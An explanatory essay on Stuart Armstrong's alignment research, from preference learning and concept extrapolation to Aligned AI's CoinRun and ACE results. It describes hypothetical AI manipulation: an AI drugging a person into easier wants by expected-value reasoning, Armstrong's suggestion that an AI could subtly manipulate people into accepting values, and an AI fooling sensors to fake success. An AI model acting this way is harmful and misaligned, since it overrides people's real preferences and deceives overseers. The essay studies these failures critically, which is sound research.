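A poker example shows how such an assumption could help. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. If she wants money and goes by the cards, she calls. She also calls if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign of a strong hand. Looking inside her reasoning might reveal which she wants. If she wants money, she would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they were above one half. If she wants to lose, she would estimate them from Bob's manner and call if they were below one half. But an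 observer would have to know what the variables in her head stand for and assume that the aim of her reasoning is what she prefers.

Asking Alice what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and believing it requires an assumption about when people know what they want and tell the truth about it. Training a language model on people's rankings of its answers requires the same kind of assumption.

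Armstrong and Mindermann's framework also shows why an AI might manipulate the person it is trying to help. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that Alice's present wants are her real ones, and that leaving her alone is worth 10. It could instead drug her into wanting something very easy to provide. That would be worth 500 if the new want counts as genuine, and 9 by her present wants if it does not. The expected value of drugging her is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 9 = 13.9, which is more than 10, so the AI would drug her.

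### Building a utility function from a person's preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda meant to supply the missing assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people provide the assumptions and definitions and the AI does most of the inferring. The agenda's main assumption is that preferences exist inside people's mental models of the world. This avoids the impossibility result because mental models are part of how a brain works, not just how a person behaves.

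Armstrong's basic unit is a partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels it. Since nobody has every relevant thought in mind at once, the AI would also consider how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wanted them short because a long question can create the preference it is meant to find.

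The AI would then group similar partial preferences, extend each group to cover all situations, put them on a common scale and add them up:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

Each *u* scores outcomes by one kind of preference, and each *w* is that preference's weight. Preferences about preferences, which Armstrong called meta-preferences, can change the weights. Suppose a woman with a free evening gives watching television a weight of 3 and helping a neighbour a weight of 2, so television comes first. If she also wants to be a more generous person, and this doubles the weight on helping, helping outweighs television by 4 to 3.

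Armstrong worked through a simple agent with contradictory preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine them. He did not expect an exact result for a real person, but he hoped that even a rough version would avoid disasters because it would include strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach could lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

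The individual steps of the agenda still require a lot of work. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues that finding partial preferences may already require an AI that understands people well. It also warns that people's views on how to combine their preferences are often terrible, so applying meta-preferences could make the result worse. Its broadest criticism is that the agenda resembles early image recognition, in which researchers designed the parts of their systems by hand until large models with few hand-designed parts overtook those systems. The history of language models supports this criticism, since training on rankings builds a usable reward function without any of the agenda's hand-designed parts.

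Armstrong also acknowledged that people tend to reject values imposed on them, so if an AI told them what they really preferred, they would probably say no. He suggested involving them in constructing those preferences, and even that the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting a result already known to be safe. The suggestion of manipulation is uncomfortable in an agenda that otherwise tries to keep the AI from influencing what it learns.

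A more basic problem is how to extend a person's preference to situations they have never considered. One reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and said the problem was working out what the concepts refer to.

### Model splintering

In 2020 Armstrong argued that most problems in AI safety share a form in which people define a goal in terms of certain features or concepts, which then break down. He called this model splintering, though he also warned himself that "cure-alls cure nothing".

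He needed a way to compare one imperfect model of the world with another. In *Technical model refinement formalism*, a model consists of a set of features *F*, a set of environments *E* and a probability distribution *Q*. For an ideal gas, the features are its pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and the environments are ordinary conditions. *Q* expresses the gas law, so it can, for example, predict the pressure from the volume, temperature and amount.

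A more detailed model describes the gas as atoms bouncing around. A translation *q* connects the two by averaging the motion of the atoms into a temperature and a pressure. Many arrangements of atoms translate into the same state of the gas. To check the old model against the new one, take all the arrangements that match a given volume, temperature and amount, and ask how likely each pressure is among them. The old law survives if

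*Q*\*(*q*⁻¹(*A*) | *q*⁻¹(*B*)) ≈ *Q*(*A* | *B*).

Here *Q*\* is the new model's distribution, *B* is what is known about the gas, *A* is the prediction, and *q*⁻¹ takes *A* or *B* to all the arrangements of atoms that translate into it. Armstrong says that with a single type of atom, the two sides can agree, and the new model only adds detail. With several types they may differ, in which case the new model also reveals an error in the old one. "A litre of gas" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, each with a slightly different law.

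A goal can splinter in the same way. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs. Counting red objects and counting cubes give the same reward, so either could be the goal. If a blue cube appears, the two counts differ and the goal has splintered. An AI that noticed this could act cautiously or ask for help.

One commenter objected that a goal can fail without any change in the AI's model. A program that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to sort them by colour, and it will then misclassify a white cat without having learned any new features. Armstrong thought the same remedies might apply to both cases. But a warning that depends on the AI refining its model would come too late for this program.

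Moral concepts can splinter too. Armstrong's examples in *“Generalised” models* were the ideas that honour is vital, that women should be protected and that happiness is important. Honour has already splintered into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and more, so an ancient Greek AI told to increase people's honour would have had to choose among them. Armstrong expected happiness to splinter in the same way.

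The formalism does not determine which rule to choose, because "count every red object except this one" also agrees with "count red objects" on all the earlier examples. Armstrong excluded such rules by considering only natural extensions, which he defined partly by simplicity, and he admitted that the definition was full of loose terms. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he said he did not know whether the formalism was useful for anything beyond helping him think.

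### Extending a concept

Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept or goal sensibly after it has splintered. In his simplest example, each training picture has either a zero above a zero, labeled "zero", or a one above a one, labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures equally well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by hundreds of other details.

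Unlabelled pictures can show which of these features matter. If many of them have a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, then the top and bottom digits vary separately while the parts of each digit stay together, so the program should consider two rules, one for each digit. If the pictures instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should consider rules about halves. The unlabelled pictures narrow hundreds of possible rules down to a few, but they cannot show which one the labeller had in mind.

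Armstrong thought that producing the right candidate interpretation was harder than choosing it. Suppose people train an AI on videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as examples of what to avoid. Taken literally, the AI's goal is to make more videos like the happy ones, and a powerful AI might fill the universe with them. The people who trained it wanted real people to be happy. An AI that is unsure which of these goals they meant has already done the harder part, in Armstrong's view, because a person can simply tell it.

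Armstrong held a "strong belief", which he said he had not proved, that the intended reading ranks close behind the literal one. An AI with a good model of the world would know that the videos show real people with feelings, and that explanation fits far better than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If the AI could rule out the literal reading, it might arrive at the intended one. Armstrong gave 40% odds that a formula exists for recognising when an AI has seized control of the measure of its own success. Such a formula would exclude the videos. But stock prices and the moons of Jupiter are weak alternatives to the intended reading. Humanoid robots that behave like happy people would also fit the videos, and Armstrong had described an AI replacing people with such robots.

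Some concepts are harder to extend to new situations than others. A car in a new colour is still a car. Inertial mass had one clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature had two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. The air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real successors as elements. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is mostly clear, but Armstrong thought they would be much harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive.

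Armstrong's favourite example of successfully extending a value is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. It shows that people can extend a moral idea well beyond what its writers meant. It is weaker evidence that an AI could do so reliably, because people today judge the result by values that this same history helped to form. Armstrong accepted that deciding what counts as a good extension is itself a value judgement, which also has to extend to new situations.

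When several readings remain, an AI can compromise. One method is to score each option by adding the logarithms of its value under each reading, so that neglecting any reading lowers the score sharply. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources to divide between happy people and happy videos. An even split scores 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, while giving 99 units to videos and 1 to people scores 2.0 + 0 = 2.0. The compromise wastes half the resources on videos but still leaves people well off. It fails if something that counts as good under one reading, such as suffering, counts as bad under another.

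Filan objected that someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want a low one as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. The person's past behaviour is consistent with this reading, and averaging it with the ordinary one gives zero. Armstrong replied that a reading in which the person suddenly cares twice as much is just as plausible, and that such odd readings tend to cancel out. Indifference (0) and doubled concern (2) do average to the original 1, but cancelling a complete reversal (−1) requires tripled concern (3).

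He also proposed adding by hand a rule that values do not reverse without a reason, and using people's preferences about their own values, since hardly anyone would endorse such a reversal. These rules are sensible, but they are normative assumptions, and Armstrong acknowledged in the interview that he had written a paper showing that such assumptions cannot be derived from observations alone.

### Extending the concept or idealising the person

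Several readers thought Armstrong's idea, which he then called value extrapolation, was the same as coherent extrapolated volition, an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more self-control, and then acts on those wishes.

Armstrong's method starts with the concept instead. To decide what "happiness" should mean in a strange future, an AI using coherent extrapolated volition would work out what a wiser version of a person would say. An AI using concept extrapolation would identify which features went with happiness in familiar settings, which of them no longer occur together, and what reasonable extensions of the concept remain. This method can begin without knowledge of human psychology, as in the doubled-digits example. Armstrong distrusted idealisation because improving a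 person might gradually lead to terrible values. He also thought that coherent extrapolated volition needs an AI that can already identify what its concepts refer to, and that extending concepts might help an AI do this.

The difference is clear when an AI is generating candidates, but it narrows when the AI has to choose one. Armstrong did not expect that asking people would work if the AI was much cleverer than they are. One alternative he mentioned was to idealise human feedback in ways that people would approve of, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposed.

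Armstrong told Filan that no theory shows that concept extrapolation can be done or that it must fail. People hold scattered and contradictory values, so there may be no single correct way to extend them, and he hoped only for one that people could accept. He considered this far more a question for experiment than for theory, and image classification was the easiest place to start.

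## Aligned AI: why it was founded and what it produced

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI to turn concept extrapolation into software that other developers could use. They met at a talk Armstrong gave on why an AI that sees only a person's behaviour will misjudge what that person wants, according to Lev-Ram (2023) in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, and later did research together. The company was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *ALIGNED AI LIMITED*. It launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. That September, AXRP introduced Armstrong as the company's "head boffin".

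### Why a company

Armstrong gave his reasons for the new venture in *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session from March 2022. He thought AI safety research was stuck on one core problem, how to extend values from one context to another. He believed that solving it was necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. Few researchers were working on it, and he and Gorman had made enough progress on the main concepts to think they could solve it. He also expected that solving 10% of the problem would bring more than 10% of the benefit, because it would make other safety methods easier.

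A charity or a university could have done the research for those reasons, but Gorman wanted a business so that alignment methods would reach more AI developers. She used to ask Armstrong how the methods would get into the AI systems that people were building, and he would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar laboratories would build them in. "But what about everybody else?" she would reply. A company could sell the methods to other developers, and it could also hire talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs in order to donate the money.

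The founders planned to start with "alignment as a service" for limited AIs, and hoped to spread the methods widely before anyone developed AGI. Gorman did not think sales would depend on regulation. She compared the product to computer-aided design software, which engineers buy because they want their bridges to stay up. Companies that use AI also want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. But design software applies principles that engineers already trust, while Aligned AI still had to find its own, which is why Gorman said it would begin with research.

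Readers of the founding announcement were interested but wanted to know what was new. One who had followed Armstrong's work for years asked what had made him think the problem was solvable. Armstrong replied that it was central to alignment, so a single error would not make all the work useless, and that he and Gorman had already developed some key concepts. His reply explained why he chose the problem but didn't identify a discovery, as the reader had asked him to.

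Another reader asked how anyone would know that the problem was solved. Armstrong said this would require understanding the algorithm's inner workings and proving theorems about it, since its behaviour alone would not be enough. He compared the situation to 1968, when nobody had landed on the moon but NASA had solved many of the component problems and could use physics to estimate the rest. For value extrapolation, he wanted success in every situation that people could fully test, such as an AI running a school from a list of moral principles. He also wanted to see attempts to break the method fail, along with checks inside the AI and strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations.

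The reader answered that most of this was what everyone in the field already wanted, and that developing the theory looked about as hard as explaining how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel. The moon comparison also makes his task look easier than it is, because NASA could rely on mechanics tested over centuries, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI will extend a value.

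One reader asked whether the company could align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and what it would charge. Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman. Other readers suggested combining alignment with services that businesses already bought, such as checks for bias and privacy problems, and the company agreed.

### The happy faces benchmark

The company's first public test used photographs of faces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) describes a set of labelled pictures in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A program trained on them might learn to recognise expressions or to read the word. Reading is easier, so a standard program would probably label an unsmiling face happy if "HAPPY" were written across it. That would be a serious mistake if people meant to train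 a detector of human emotion, but correct if they meant to train a text reader.

The program must produce both classifiers. It also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The mix rate is the proportion of these mixed pictures, and a lower rate makes the task harder. Once the program has both classifiers, a person can say how to classify one mixed picture, which determines how the program should classify all the others.

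Aligned AI scored a method on how accurately its two classifiers identified words and expressions in a balanced set of pictures. Two classifiers that both read the word would get every word and half the expressions right, averaging 75%, so only scores above that show progress. The company's own unpublished method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

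The company compared its method with DivDis, which Lee et al. proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis also learns several rules that fit the labelled data but disagree on new data, then uses a little extra information to choose one. It works best when the two features are independent, which here means a mix rate of about 50%. Aligned AI's method did better when mixed pictures were rare, but the existence of DivDis weakens the founders' claim that mainstream researchers were neglecting the problem.

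One commenter pointed out that a program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, match two of them to the labelled data, and build both classifiers from the result. The commenter did not expect this approach to win, but it shows how much easier the task becomes when designers know that there are exactly two features. Another asked what would stop contestants from cropping the pictures to separate the words from the faces, and the company said that would be cheating. The first commenter replied that a paying customer would want a product to use all available knowledge. The company explained that the benchmark was a toy version of a monitoring tool, which would help engineers notice when a concept had splintered in a system already in use.

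### CoinRun

The company's best-known result addresses goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids lava and monsters, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin. If the coin is at the far right of every training level, an agent that simply goes right earns the same reward as one that seeks the coin. Agents tend to learn to go right, and they run past the coin when somebody moves it.

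In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. Their baseline was a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

They then trained an agent with ACE, the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. This agent also began in levels with the coin at the right, where it gathered examples of situations that did and did not earn a reward. It then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards, moving mostly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the earlier examples and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin.

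The agent could handle the ambiguity in two ways. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two reward functions. The other version showed a person one high-scoring image for each function, and the person picked the image with the right goal, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

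| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". That figure compares the margins in the right-hand column, 16.20 and 3.63. The margin is a reasonable measure, since an agent that only goes right will run into many coins by accident. But ACE got the coin in about a fifth more levels than the standard agent. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so "solving", the word in the paper's subtitle, is too strong.

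The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal changed. In one level, both agents jump over the coin. The ACE agent then turns back for it, while the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall until time runs out. In another level, monsters stand between the agent and the right-hand side. The standard agent will not go near them, but the ACE agent goes straight to a coin in front of them.

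Only ACE agents trained further in the new levels, so some of their improvement could come from practice with the new layouts, although the extra training was short, at 0.05% of the original 200 million steps. In a fairer comparison, the standard agent would have had the same practice while being rewarded for going right. The paper also gives one score for each agent, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

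A simpler remedy is to vary the coin's position during the original training, so that going right no longer always earns the reward. This works if the designers know in advance that position will matter and can supply rewards for the varied levels. ACE is meant for cases where they don't know this, although it still needs examples of the new situation to find the second goal.

ACE's need for examples matters most where mistakes are dangerous. In the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup*, Kahn (2023) compares the coin problem to the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Kahn attributes the crash to training data that showed pedestrians only at crosswalks. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE made good progress with half of its 50 examples, and that the company wanted it to find the right goal on the first unfamiliar case. A car would need that ability to avoid the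 first such crash. The 59% score that Kahn calls the previous best actually came from the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained for their own comparison.

Armstrong argued in *Alignment can improve generalisation*, a post announcing the result, that solving goal misgeneralisation would be a huge step towards alignment, and that methods which work in small problems might plausibly extend to dangerous ones. A commenter doubted that the most dangerous systems would need such methods, arguing that an AI able to do science would notice that "go right" and "get the coin" both fit its experience, and would run an experiment or ask someone. But an agent that already wants to go right may work out that people meant the coin and still go right.

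How agents' goals carry over to new settings is still an open question. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one goal and then another. The agents still valued features of the first goal even when the second goal did not include them. The ACE agent also learned one goal and then trained on another, so its old preference for going right may have partly survived. The mazes are too different from CoinRun for these results to prove that, but the results are a reason to test for it.

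### How ACE works

In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues called ACE proprietary and did not explain how it found its two reward functions. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas and training settings for a version that classifies images and text, and mentions a pending patent. It does not cover agents, so how the version used in CoinRun works remains undisclosed.

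The published version trains two classifiers at once. Both must give the right answers on the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, ACE finds the examples where they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently. Suppose the labelled pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and an unlabelled picture shows a waterbird on land. The first classifier gives a 70% chance that the answer is "waterbird", and the second gives a 60% chance that it is "landbird". The chance that they disagree in this way is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If that is among the highest values, ACE adds a penalty:

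penalty = −log *p*₁(waterbird) − log *p*₂(landbird)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.87. It falls to 0.10 if both classifiers become 95% sure of their different answers, so training pushes them to disagree. One can end up recognising birds and the other backgrounds.

ACE does not penalise most agreements between its two classifiers, because many unlabelled pictures show a waterbird on water, for which both should give the same answer. The user sets a minimum mix rate, which determines how many disagreements ACE selects. With 64 unlabelled pictures at a time, it eventually selects 32 disagreements if the minimum is 50% and 7 if it is 10%. Daniels and colleagues prove that, for two concepts that match perfectly in the labelled data, the correct pair of classifiers has the lowest possible penalty as long as the minimum is not above the true mix rate. A rival method, DivDis, instead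 favours classifiers whose answers are statistically independent. Another, D-BAT, pushes them to disagree on everything.

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets, including pictures of vehicles paired with digits, celebrity faces, and pairs of sentences. They varied the true mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above but poorly below that.

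They also used the original waterbirds dataset, whose labelled pictures include a few birds on the wrong background. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives this percentage for the combination of bird and background on which each method did worst.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
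| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in identifying birds is small compared with the variation between runs. Its lead of nearly 18 points on backgrounds matters more for concept extrapolation, which needs both candidates to be good before anyone chooses between them. With a minimum of 10%, however, ACE was only about a point better than DivDis on backgrounds and was worse on birds.

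The test closest to AI safety concerned measurement tampering. An AI told to protect a diamond might fool the sensors instead of keeping the diamond in its vault, and a second program has to tell real successes from faked ones. On the diamond dataset, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method. On a second dataset, of stories, it came second. The best method learns from cases where the sensors contradict each other. ACE doesn't need such cases, so it might help against an AI that fools every sensor at once. The language models in these tests were small, with about 350 million and one billion parameters.

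Daniels and colleagues acknowledge two fundamental limits. Users have to choose the minimum mix rate, and the paper's rule for choosing it is ad hoc, because the researchers set its threshold after seeing the true mix rates and test results. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case neither may match what people meant. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification*, a study of this family of methods, found that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could cut accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that adding more candidate rules did not fix the problem. This is a serious difficulty for a company that hoped to sell a general service, because each customer's data might need its own choice of model and settings.

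### Products, policy and the state of the company

Aligned AI also worked on problems that businesses already recognised. In September 2023, it and another Oxford organisation, Haia, ranked 13 chatbots by gender bias, according to SiliconANGLE's *A new study finds ChatGPT is quite gender-biased* (2023). Their algorithm, FaAIr, measured how much a chatbot's output changed when a prompt referred to a man instead of a woman. GPT-4 was the most biased on prompts about work but ranked near the middle on fiction, and the older open model GPT-J was the least biased overall. Armstrong, by then the company's chief technology officer, said the industry needed numerical benchmarks to track improvement. FaAIr provides such a benchmark, but a difference in output is not always unfair, since a good answer to a medical question may depend on the patient's sex.

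Gorman also suggested using ACE for content moderation, and Kahn reports that it had done well on a test for detecting toxic language. Armstrong and Gorman also worked on screening prompts, using a second language model to judge whether a request was safe before a chatbot answered it. With two co-authors, they argued in *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* (2023) that European law should cover algorithms that change people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann had described the same danger with a hypothetical AI that drugs a person into wanting something easier to provide.

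The company's ambitions were large for its resources. In August 2023 Lev-Ram described it as building an alternative to OpenAI, with a model whose concepts would match people's. The following month, Kahn reported that it had raised $730,000 from individual investors at a valuation of $24 million. Gorman told Lev-Ram that the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle, but neither article names a customer or gives revenue figures. In his CoinRun post, Armstrong had promised that ACE and several demonstrations would "be available for testing soon". The method's formulas appeared two years later, in the 2025 paper.

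Companies House listed Aligned AI as active after a filing in March 2024. The September 2025 paper lists the company as Armstrong's and Gorman's affiliation and as one of the paper's funders. Its first author, Oliver Daniels, was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. None of these records shows whether Aligned AI ever had paying customers, or what it and Armstrong did in 2026.
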